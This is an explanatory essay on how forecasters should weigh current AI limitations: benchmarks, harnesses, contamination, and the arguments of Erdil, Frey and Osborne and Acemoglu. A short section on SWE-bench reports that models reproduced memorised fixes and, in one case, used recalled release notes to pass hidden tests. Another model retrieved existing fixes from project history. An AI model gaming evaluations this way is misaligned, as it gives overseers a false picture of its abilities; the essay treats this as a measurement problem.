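# How forecasters should treat current technical limitations when predicting AI progress

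## The forecaster's question and the terms it needs

AI forecasting is the practice of estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and by when. It often starts when the best current systems cannot do some task and someone drafting a law or setting a budget wants to know when, if ever, they will be able to. Forecasters disagree about how much weight to give the current failure. Some argue that predictions based on present failures systematically underestimate progress. Others point to decades of confident promises about AI that failed because the people making them dismissed real obstacles.

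For example, a couple might hand the planning of their 100-guest wedding to an AI agent, a model that uses tools such as email, a web browser and a means of payment to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. The agent would have to find a venue within the budget, correspond with caterers and photographers, track replies, keep the seating plan and schedule the toasts. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra had given this about a 20 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2026. In August of that year, in the Planned Obsolescence blog post *hurtling through 2026* (2026), she judged it still far off.

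Planning a wedding is difficult partly because the decisions depend on one another. Wedding planners in the United Arab Emirates, interviewed for Gulf News' *Guest Lists to Budgets*, start with the guest count because it determines which rooms are big enough and what dinner will cost. Yet the first guest list is rarely the final one. In one planner's example of five events at 400 dirhams a head each, fifty extra guests add 100,000 dirhams, not counting flowers. Several planners advise starting nine to 12 months ahead, so an agent would have to keep a plan coherent for most of a year while the people it serves change their minds.

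### How developers make current models

A leading AI model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength (the "weights"). Developers build the network but don't write the rules by which it plans or converses. Instead, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights whenever the network's output misses its target.

Most of this happens in pretraining. The network processes an enormous body of text, images and other data, and with text it mostly practises predicting the next word or fragment of a word. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has wide knowledge but is not yet a good assistant.

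Developers then refine the model, largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, and the procedure strengthens whatever led to rewarded outputs and weakens whatever led to penalised ones. The reward can come from people who rate the answers or from an automatic check, such as running the model's code or comparing its answer to a sum with the known result. The difference matters to forecasters because automatic checks cost little and developers can repeat them millions of times, whereas some outcomes, such as whether a wedding went well, can be checked only by holding the real event.

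Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating point operations). Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs probably use more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. Five years of such growth would multiply training compute by 5<sup>5</sup>, or roughly 3,000. Compute also affects performance after training. "Reasoning" models work through intermediate steps before they answer, and they often do better on hard problems when given compute for more steps, so the same model can pass or fail a task depending on how much compute it is given.

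A model can also pass or fail a test depending on its harness, the software around it during the test: its tools, memory, prompts and budget. Bengio and colleagues call much of this "scaffolding". An agent without access to a calendar will plan a wedding badly, but its failure will reveal very little about the underlying model.

### Benchmarks and limitations

Researchers mostly compare AI systems using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred mathematics problems with known answers. Once the best systems all score close to the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and no longer distinguishes between them.

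Some measurements avoid a ceiling of 100 per cent by using task length. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon at that rate means that the model succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may need only minutes. When such a quantity grows steadily, forecasters describe its pace by how long it takes to double, called the doubling time.

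High scores can overstate how capable a model is. The test questions may have appeared in its training data, a problem known as contamination, and Bengio and colleagues describe a wider "evaluation gap" between how systems perform in controlled tests and in practice. The tidy tasks that make good test items lack complications of real work such as pop-up windows and half-answered emails.

A limitation here means something the best current AI systems fail to do at a stated level of reliability and under stated test conditions. Suppose planning a wedding takes 200 steps and an AI agent gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all 200 right is 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 13 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per step, it is about 82 per cent. This calculation is crude, because real agents correct some of their mistakes and many mistakes do no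 harm. Still, a system can look competent at every part of a job and fail at the whole, so whether it can do the job depends on how often it must succeed and with what help.

### Three meanings of "cannot"

People use the same word for three different claims:

1. AI cannot do X now.
2. AI will not do X by a given date.
3. AI built this way can never do X.

"AI cannot do X now" is a claim about existing systems, and a single fair success refutes it. Confirming it is harder because results depend on the examples and the wording of the prompt. Bengio and colleagues point out that testers therefore struggle to prove with high confidence that a system is unable to do something. Such claims also become outdated. Using evidence published before December 2025, they list independent work on multi-day projects among the things most experts agreed AI could not do. Anyone who repeats that a year later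 is making a new claim, which needs new evidence.

"AI will not do X by a given date" is a forecast, and it does not follow from AI's failure to do X today. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, classify such dated claims as "timelines and outcome predictions". In her original list for 2026 on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra was "pretty sure" that in January AI could organise neither a child's birthday party for about 20 guests nor a 100-guest wedding, but she expected it to manage the party, though not the wedding, by the end of the year. A dated claim can also come true for reasons that have little to do with ability. If weddings take nine months to arrange, an agent that first becomes good enough in October will not have organised one from start to finish by the end of the year.

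"AI built this way can never do X" is by far the strongest of the three claims, and its meaning depends on what "built this way" covers. The speaker may mean any model pretrained on text, or only a model whose weights stay fixed once training ends. Unless the speaker specifies which, people will argue again about whether the claim applies each time developers add a new component. Even a sound proof may rule out less than it seems to. Armstrong and colleagues discuss Bruce Edmonds, who argued from a mathematical theorem that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. That result still allows for a program that outperforms every human in every situation humans will ever meet, so it hardly constrains the future of AI. And if one design really can't do X, developers can change the design, so a correct "never" about today's models need not imply that AI in general will arrive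 late.

Everyday writing doesn't distinguish between these meanings. In *AI can plan your dream event*, an opinion piece for *Newsweek*, Konsel-Taylor (2026) writes, "Algorithms cannot navigate every cultural requirement or build relationships." The sentence names no system, date or design, so a reader could take it in any of the three senses. Her main point is that people should keep the final decision when their money and their wedding are at stake, which could be right even if agents became superb planners. This affects a forecast only indirectly, because couples who agree with her will not hand over the job.

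### Putting a number on it

A dated claim becomes useful once it carries a probability. "Twenty per cent by the end of 2026" commits the forecaster to a specific estimate. It takes a batch of forecasts to show that such estimates are wrong, because a single event with a 20 per cent chance may well happen. Cotra put about 80 per cent on each of five easier tasks, so she expected to get four of the five right. If all five had failed, her judgement would have looked poor. A superforecaster is a generalist with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts.

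When forecasting a quantity, forecasters often give a median, the value they think the true figure is equally likely to be above or below. Cotra's median for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026 (that month's revenue times 12) was $110 billion. She also gave a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th percentile of $300 billion, meaning a one-in-five chance of revenue below $60 billion and a one-in-five chance of revenue above $300 billion. This range extends much further above the median than below it, which readers couldn't tell from the median alone.

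A forecaster's median date is the date by which she thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose she gives the AI-organised wedding a 20 per cent chance by the end of 2026, 35 per cent by the end of 2027 and 50 per cent by the end of 2029. Her median date is the end of 2029, but she also thinks it quite possible that the wedding will happen two years sooner, or never. If she put the chance of its ever happening below one half, she would have no median date. Surveys add to the confusion because they use "median forecast" to mean the middle answer when the panel's answers are put in order. That median can look settled even when the panel disagrees widely.

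### Two opposite errors

A forecaster can mistake a temporary limitation for a permanent one. Armstrong and colleagues open their classification of predictions with a remark, which they attribute to a Boeing engineer, that nobody would ever build a plane bigger than the 247, which held ten people. A forecaster who makes this mistake will predict that the milestone will come later than it does, or that it will never come.

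The forecaster can also ignore a lasting limitation and predict the milestone too early. The founders of the field made this mistake in the 1950s, when they expected rapid progress on problems that remained unsolved for decades.

The errors are hard to avoid because temporary and lasting limitations look the same at the time, since in both cases the system tries a task and fails. A general attitude toward limitations won't solve this, because a habit that protects against one error invites the other. A forecaster who discounts every obstacle will never mistake a temporary one for a permanent one, but will overlook those that last. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar pair of pitfalls for governments, which may underestimate fast-emerging abilities or overreact to technical advances that never translate into practical use. Rules made too early can entrench measures that do not work, while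 waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people unprotected.

### Three methods and an order of work

Trend extrapolation is forecasting by continuing a measured series into the future. If a score has risen at a steady rate for years, the forecaster assumes it will keep rising at that rate and finds the date when it will reach the level she cares about. She doesn't need to know what drives the rise, but she does need a series of measurements over time, which the observation "no agent has done it yet" doesn't provide.

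To make a resource-based estimate, a forecaster works out how much computation and data a task should need and how good the algorithms must be, then estimates when developers will have all of that. Forecasters often use the human brain as a guide, since it shows that some physical system can do the task with a brain's resources.

A reference class is a set of past cases judged similar to the present one. The base rate is the share of those cases that had a given outcome, and forecasters use it as a starting probability. For the wedding, a forecaster might collect tasks that informed people thought AI couldn't do and count how many it could do within a year. Armstrong and colleagues call this the outside view and observe that its users seldom justify why their cases belong together. Most disputes about the method start over that grouping.

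Before choosing among these, a forecaster has to decide whether current failures deserve much weight, because Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that they mislead anyone looking more than a few years ahead. If she does give them weight, she should check that a reported failure still occurs with the newest models and a decent harness. She should then identify its cause. An agent that forgets in March what the caterer agreed to in January has a different problem from one that believes everything the caterer tells it, and the two problems may be solved at very different times.

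The forecaster chooses a method based on the cause and the available data. She can extend the trend if scores have been climbing, but has to reason from resources if every system still scores near zero. She can check either result against base rates from the history of AI and other technologies. Many milestones involve more than one gap, meaning an ability that current systems still lack and the milestone requires. The extreme case is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary considerably between authors. To forecast AGI, she must turn a long list of gaps into a date, knowing that the list is probably incomplete. She is likely to end up with several conflicting estimates, which she must combine into one forecast.

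## The argument that present limitations mislead forecasters

Erdil set out his case against forecasting from present limitations in March 2025, in the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Forecasters who start from what AI does today expect its abilities to spread only to similar tasks.
2. The kind of task that AI does well has changed repeatedly, in ways those forecasters did not foresee.
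3. Most of the economic value AI will create lies in tasks it cannot yet do.
4. Forecasts anchored on present abilities will therefore be too low.

Erdil thinks even forecasters who try to allow for new abilities tend to imagine cheaper and better versions of today's products, which in 2025 meant improved chatbots and image generators. But the field had already changed character twice. For decades, programmers wrote the rules that computers followed. Between about 2012 and 2019, the dominant method was supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answers, and AI looked like a tool for classifying things and predicting outcomes. Then models trained on vast amounts of unlabelled text and images proved able to write, program and draw. Erdil expects the next decade to bring changes just as large.

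He asserts the premise about economic value without measuring it, but an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, whom he criticises, supports it. Acemoglu estimates that tasks exposed to language models account for only about 20 per cent of wages in the American economy. If AI ever does a good part of the work behind the other 80 per cent, most of its economic effect will probably come from that work.

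Erdil limits his criticism to forecasts that look more than a few years ahead, and he concedes that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict progress on tasks that AI already does with some minimal competence. Extrapolation becomes less reliable for tasks at which every system fails. Remote office work and robotics, for example, lacked good benchmarks in early 2025. Even with such benchmarks, he argues, scores would have been so low that a straight line through them might not have reached the top for decades or centuries, and benchmark scores do not rise in straight lines. For such tasks, he prefers to estimate their inherent difficulty, using the human brain as a guide.

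Forecasts made for 2025 fit the concession fairly well. Around the start of that year, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at its end. Many were junior AI professionals who expected fast progress. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the best score had been 2 per cent until OpenAI's o3 model raised it to 24. The median forecast was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. The largest miss on a benchmark was on Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity challenges, where the median forecast was 62 per cent and the best system reached 82. Epoch AI reviewed the results and, based on the few dozen explanations that respondents gave, attributes part of that miss to people who focused on how hard the tasks were instead of extending the trend.

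### Frey and Osborne's forecast

Erdil takes one of his examples from labour economics, Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), which estimated how susceptible 702 American occupations were to automation. He quotes their remark that what computers can do depends on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency, and says deep learning proved this prediction wrong.

The remark does appear in the paper, but as a starting point. Frey and Osborne cited earlier work by Acemoglu and David Autor for it, then argued that the older view was becoming outdated. Given enough data, an algorithm could find patterns that no programmer had spelled out, so automation was "no longer confined to routine tasks". They also made a version of Erdil's argument against their predecessors. In 2004 Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules for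 a left turn across oncoming traffic, and six years later Google announced that it had modified several cars to drive themselves. Frey and Osborne kept the older view's requirement that someone be able to measure whether the machine has succeeded. Erdil accepts a form of this too, because a clear measure of success makes reinforcement learning easier.

His criticism applies better to the next step in their paper, where they replaced the old boundary with a new one based on three "engineering bottlenecks": perceiving and handling objects in cluttered surroundings, creative intelligence and social intelligence. They thought machines were unlikely to master complex tasks of these kinds within a decade or two.

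To quantify this, they and a group of machine learning researchers picked 70 occupations and judged whether "state of the art" equipment could do all the tasks in each, given enough data. They then trained a statistical model to reproduce those judgements from nine ratings in an official database, such as the manual dexterity, originality and persuasion that an occupation requires, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for all 702 occupations. When they trained the model on half of the 70 occupations, it reproduced their judgements on the other half well. This showed that their judgements were consistent, but not that they were correct, since no outcomes existed yet. Any mistake they made about which tasks would be hard to automate could carry over from the 70 occupations to the rest.

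The resulting estimate was still high. Occupations with a probability of automation above 0.7 made up 47 per cent of American employment, and Frey and Osborne thought machines could potentially take them over in "perhaps a decade or two". Anyone who cites this paper as a forecast that was too low must answer critics who think it was far too high. *Is the AI Bubble About to Burst?*, published by Verso Books, objects that no labour market catastrophe had followed by 2020. That objection applies more to the commentators who predicted mass unemployment than to Frey and Osborne, who estimated what machines could technically do. They did not predict how many jobs would be lost, which would also depend on wages, regulation and public resistance.

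### Which tasks gave way

A decade later, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne asked whether they had underestimated automation. They had rated journalists, scientists, software engineers, art directors and architects as low-risk, but by 2023 language models were writing essays and code, and image generators threatened designers' work. In 2013 they had noted that chat programs could not pass for human even in a text-only conversation. Now they thought AI might replace people in many virtual settings. In their model, they had treated negotiation skill, one of its nine ratings, as protecting a job from automation, but they now mentioned that Walmart was using AI to negotiate prices with some vendors.

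In 2013 Frey and Osborne argued that machines would soon take over legal writing and truck driving but not persuasion. In 2023 they reported that companies had so far confined autonomous vehicles to fairly structured places such as harbours, mines and warehouses, although robotaxi trials were under way in several cities. They had overestimated progress in driving and underestimated it in conversation, so their clearest mistakes concern which tasks would be automated. It is harder to judge whether they were also wrong about how many, because their forecast period of "a decade or two" extends to 2033.

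Some of the best forecasting in Frey and Osborne's 2013 paper comes where they asked what a machine would need in order to do a task. They wrote that a subtle joke would require a store of knowledge as rich as a person's and some way of scoring subtlety, and ten years later they observed that developers had both. They also wrote that large databases of code might eventually allow algorithms to learn to write programs from a description, even though their own model rated software engineers as safe from automation. In these cases, asking what a task requires gave better guidance than rating how human and difficult it seemed, which favours Erdil's approach.

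That approach can change the order in which forecasters expect tasks to be automated. In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues estimated which jobs language models could affect and concluded that tasks requiring scientific skills would tend to be less exposed. Erdil expects science to be relatively exposed to AI in general, on the grounds that people have highly efficient methods for seeing and moving but not for scientific reasoning.

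In their 2023 article, Frey and Osborne again inferred AI's limits from the models then available. They suspected that language models were near the limit of what their design allowed, because training data could hardly grow by several orders of magnitude and developers might not use much more compute for training. They expected invented facts to remain a problem and thought that scaling up existing models alone would not greatly widen the scope of automation. Their doubt about compute was misplaced, since Bengio and colleagues later estimated that training compute was growing fivefold each year.

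The rest of Frey and Osborne's forecast is difficult to score because it was conditional on no "major breakthroughs". Erdil points to the jump in mathematics scores that came with reasoning models. Frey and Osborne could call that a breakthrough, so that the result doesn't count against their forecast, or an extension of existing models, in which case the forecast looks poor. Anyone making such a forecast should say what would count as a breakthrough and how likely one is. Otherwise, a reader can't turn the forecast into a probability for any date.

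### Prediction machines and the one-second rule

For the period of supervised learning, Erdil cites *Prediction Machines* (2018), a book by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. He quotes them as describing recent machine learning as an advance in statistics, specifically in generating predictions, and as expecting cheap prediction to emerge "in surprising new places". These passages are weak evidence that forecasts ran low. The economists don't name anything in them that AI would fail to do, and "surprising new places" could include uses nobody had thought of. Their description is also not plainly false of later systems, since a language model spends most of its training predicting the next word. A reader could still have gone badly wrong by assuming that prediction would be useful only for the kinds of task firms already used it for.

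Erdil also reproduces a table of what AI could do in 2016, which the AI researcher Andrew Ng compiled for *Harvard Business Review*. The table omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics. In the article, *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Now* (2016), Ng was explaining supervised learning, which he described as learning to produce a response B from an input A. He wrote that a photo tagger needs tens to hundreds of thousands of pictures, with labels for whether they contain people, and that speech recognition needs tens of thousands of hours of audio with transcripts.

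Ng added a rule of thumb that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or in the near future. He repeated it a year later in a talk, *The State of Artificial Intelligence*. Read literally, the rule does not imply that AI can't do slower tasks. It also concerns the near future, whereas Erdil compares the table with the AI of nine years later, so the table contains no failed prediction.

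It does support his premise that the kind of task AI does well keeps changing. Anyone who had used it in 2016 to predict the next decade would have missed most of what mattered, largely because developers stopped needing a separate labelled collection for each task. When a model learns by predicting the next word, A is everything so far and B is the word that follows, so the answers are already in the text.

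### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

Erdil's most recent example is the ten-year economic forecast in Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), circulated as a working paper in 2024. Acemoglu estimated the effect of AI with a version of Hulten's theorem, under which the productivity gain for a whole economy is roughly the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on each.

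As Erdil reconstructs the sum, Acemoglu took from Eloundou and colleagues that about 20 per cent of tasks, weighted by wages, are exposed to language models. A study by Svanberg and colleagues (2024) suggested that automation would be worth the cost for only 23 per cent of exposed tasks. Acemoglu assumed a saving of about 30 per cent on labour, and since labour is about half the cost of these tasks, the total saving is about 15 per cent. Multiplying the three gives

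0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 = 0.0069, or about 0.7 per cent over ten years.

Erdil gets 0.8 per cent because he converts the 15 per cent saving into a productivity gain of 17.6 per cent (1/0.85 − 1), whereas the theorem uses the saving itself. The difference is trivial. A more important error is that he introduces the 0.7 per cent as growth in economic output, when it is growth in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts that growth at about 0.06 per cent a year. Output can rise by more than productivity because firms also invest more, and MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives Acemoglu's estimate for GDP growth as 1.1 to 1.6 per cent over the decade. That is still far below the 7 per cent that Goldman Sachs predicted for the world economy, one of the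 forecasts Walsh compares it with in *A new look at the economics of AI*.

Suppose a forecaster accepts the formula but not the assumption that AI's abilities stay as they are. She doesn't know which further tasks AI will learn to do, so she gives each task in the unexposed 80 per cent a one-in-four chance of becoming exposed. Expected exposure is then 20 + 0.25 × 80 = 40 per cent, and the productivity gain doubles. The table shows the results when she changes the other inputs too.

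| Tasks exposed | Share of those worth automating | Cost saving per task | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 15% | 0.7% |
| 40% | 23% | 15% | 1.4% |
| 100% | 23% | 15% | 3.5% |
| 40% | 50% | 15% | 3.0% |
| 40% | 50% | 30% | 6.0% |

Wider exposure alone has a limited effect. Even if AI could help with every task in the economy, the gain would be only 3.5 per cent if automation were still profitable in 23 per cent of cases and saved 15 per cent each time. Erdil is right that the result depends on the assumption of fixed capability, but only if "capability" includes the cost and quality of AI's work as well as whether it can do a task at all. The 23 per cent figure is especially doubtful because Acemoglu applied it to language models, while Svanberg and colleagues were studying computer vision. The larger results in the table are rough because the theorem is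 an approximation that works best for small changes.

Acemoglu's defence rests largely on the ten-year limit. He leaves out gains from better science because they may not arrive within ten years. An ability that first appears in year eight and takes firms several years to adopt will also add little by year ten. He also doubts that anyone yet knows what new tasks generative AI will create for people. The economist Tyler Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that if many of the gains come in years 10 to 15, the paper is misleading even if its words are literally defensible. He also questioned how economists could separate new science from productivity growth. Erdil calls Acemoglu's figure reasonable for a technology that amounts to better language models, but the two disagree about whether AI will remain that for ten years.

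Acemoglu's forecast that AI will add about 0.7 per cent to American productivity over a decade runs to 2034, so it has not yet resolved. Even then it will be easier to refute than to confirm. American productivity has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1947, or about 22 per cent a decade, and an extra 0.7 per cent would be almost impossible to detect within that. An extra 10 per cent from AI would clearly show that the forecast was wrong.

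### Errors in both directions

Erdil picked his examples after seeing how AI had developed, so they can't show how often forecasts based on present limitations fail. Measuring that would require collecting claims made in a given year about what AI could not do, without knowing their outcomes, and counting how many held up. Some would have. In 2013, Frey and Osborne said that jobs centred on complex perception and manipulation were relatively safe, and in 2023 they judged that this was still true. In the 1960s, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus expressed doubts about the AI of his day that held up longer than many of the field's promises. Erdil also doesn't measure the accuracy of the method he recommends. His best-known example of it is Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029, which could not yet be checked when Erdil wrote.

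His premises also don't fully support his conclusion. If the tasks AI does well change unpredictably, a forecaster should be less certain about any particular task, but she has no reason from that alone to expect AI to do it well sooner. Respondents to the 2025 survey erred in both directions. They underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, expecting $16 billion when the figure was $30.4 billion. They overestimated the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, expecting 88 per cent when the best system reached 80.9. They also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or technological advances as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6 per cent did.

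Erdil's conclusion holds better for totals than for individual tasks. AI systems as a group rarely lose an ability once they have it, so the number of tasks they can do today is roughly a minimum for the number they will be able to do later. A forecaster who adds nothing for future abilities will put the total too low, unless she also makes an opposite mistake, such as overestimating how quickly firms will adopt the technology. The same reasoning doesn't tell her when an agent will be able to plan a wedding, which could be one of the next tasks AI systems learn to do or one of the last.

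Epoch AI describes Erdil as having publicly argued for timelines of several decades, whereas Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, had a median date for AGI of around 2031. They differ crucially over how much rising benchmark scores indicate progress towards machines that can replace human workers. Erdil can expect scores to climb quickly and still expect AGI late, because he thinks benchmarks leave out much of what human work requires. His calculation from the brain's resources gives at least a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2030, which is compatible with a median date decades later. A forecaster who accepts Erdil's argument about present limitations has one less reason to predict a late date, but still needs evidence to predict an early one.

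## Checking that a reported limitation is real and current

A forecaster has to know that a limitation exists before she can ask what it implies about the future. Many reports of AI failure rest on old models, missing tools or faulty tests, and many reports of AI success have similar defects. She can find most of these problems by checking how the testers ran the test.

### Which model failed, and when

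Bowman (2021) argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that researchers who study language systems often understate what the best ones can do. He sampled ten papers on the behaviour of pretrained models, all from a major 2021 conference. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT, which Google had released in autumn 2018. The median lag between a model's release and the paper analysing its failures was nearly three years. At another conference later that year, the median lag was two years.

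Papers can also keep citing a limitation after newer systems have reduced it. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that adding text to a passage could fool reading-comprehension systems without fooling people. The best system they studied fell from a score of 81 to 39. XLNet, a model from 2019, fell only from 89 to 69 on the same test. The weakness had shrunk but not disappeared, yet later papers still cited the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems".

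A recent date on a paper doesn't guarantee that a limitation is current either, because the tests may have used an old model. BERT scored slightly below chance on a set of Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun refers to (for example, what "it" means in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big"). DeBERTa, a newer model, scored 96 per cent. The two models were similar enough in design that researchers could usually have run the same analysis on both. Anyone who tested only BERT in 2021 was describing a failure that the best system no longer had.

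Bowman's figures come from a few academic papers and are now old, but today a much shorter lag can mislead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the pass rate of leading models on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. The benchmark has serious faults, but a result on it could still go out of date before a journal had finished reviewing the paper.

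### Tools, memory and budget

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games in which the player must discover the rules and the goal by experiment. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness began deleting the oldest part.

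OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with "compaction", which summarises a long history so the model can continue from the summary. With these two changes, the score rose to 38.3 per cent. Scores on this benchmark depend on how many actions a player needs compared with a human baseline, so people don't average 100 either. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48.

OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own models, but in September ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, found a similar effect with OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results under two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only what the model writes in its notes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

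| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher under the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than under the Standard harness at maximum effort. A bigger budget wouldn't have closed the gap, since the Standard run that scored 62.7 per cent cost about $26,000 and the Provider Adapter run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $19,000.

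Both scores are correct, and a forecaster should choose between them based on her question. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and it believes a future AGI should succeed under those conditions. Someone who wants to know whether an agent could plan a wedding should use the Provider Adapter score, since a company selling such an agent would surely let it remember its own plans. The lower score still shows a weakness, because Astra's notes to itself did not make up for the reasoning it lost.

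### Whether the test is sound

Some researchers build a test from a model's own errors by asking people to write questions and keeping only those the model gets wrong. A model that answers 99 of every 100 ordinary questions correctly will still score zero on a test made only of the questions it misses, and similar models will do badly too. Bowman points out that someone could build such a test against a careful human, since people disagree about many judgements of language and the answer key records only the majority view. A test like this can help researchers find weak spots, but they can learn almost nothing from its scores about how often a model fails in general.

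Other tests are unfair by accident. For each of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified, the model is given a description and the existing code, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138.

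The most common fault, found in 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, was a test that rejected correct solutions because they differed from the original programmer's. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, a name that didn't appear in the problem description. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

About 82 of the problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, are faulty. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so these faults could account for most of the remaining 19 points. Respondents to the survey from the start of 2025 expected a score of 88 by the end of that year, but a model that failed every faulty problem could have reached only about 84. Their forecast of the score was too high, but this is poor evidence that they overestimated AI's ability to program.

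### Limitations that only look solved

The same benchmark also made models look better than they were. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem, over up to 15 turns, to find out what they remembered from training. All three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did both for one problem when given only the problem's ID. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't call for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered from the project's release notes when that parameter was added.

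Strict tests lowered the 80.9 per cent score, and contamination raised it. The audit doesn't establish which effect was larger, so a forecaster can't correct the score by adding a few points and needs a different test instead.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then audited it and withdrew the recommendation. It estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks are broken. An independent auditor, in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15 to 24 per cent of the cases unsolvable. But some faults favour the model. OpenAI's reviewers found that the main fault in 9.4 per cent of tasks was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. An automated review, with a human making the final judgement, put that figure at 4.1 per cent.

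Models could also look up the answers. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, describes an experiment by Cursor, which makes a programming tool and its own competing model. In 63 per cent of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 solved at its highest setting, it retrieved an existing fix from the project's version history or the web. When Cursor blocked both routes, the score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. Retrieved fixes had accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but only 14 points were lost, so the model could apparently solve roughly three-quarters of those tasks without retrieving a fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding similar copying.

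Looking up a fix is sensible for a working programmer. It makes a forecast misleading only because the most economically important tasks are ones nobody has solved yet, so there is no fix to look up.

A change of harness can produce a false success as easily as a false failure. After Astra's release, many reports compared its score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still remarkable, but part of the apparent progress came from the change in test conditions.

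People can draw too broad a claim from even a perfect score on a sound test. Bowman cites a prominent 2018 paper that announced human parity in machine translation, which he thinks severely overstated what the system had achieved. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents ARC-AGI-3 as a benchmark that the model has saturated. ARC Prize agrees that this is a major advance but points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. A forecaster could reasonably cross "learning an unfamiliar game" off her list of limitations, but she should keep "learning an unfamiliar job" on it until someone tests that.

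### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models suffer a "complete accuracy collapse" once puzzles become complex enough. They tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four kinds of puzzle at increasing sizes, with 25 attempts at each size. The models had no tools, and Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens (words and word fragments).

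The best-known puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so eight disks take 255 and ten take 1,023. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks and scored almost nothing on slightly larger stacks. Supplying the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The models mostly failed once there were three pairs, even though that version takes only 11 moves. Some readers took these results as proof of a general limit. Communications of the ACM's *A knockout blow for LLMs* presented them as further evidence that such models cannot reason reliably beyond the kind of data they trained on.

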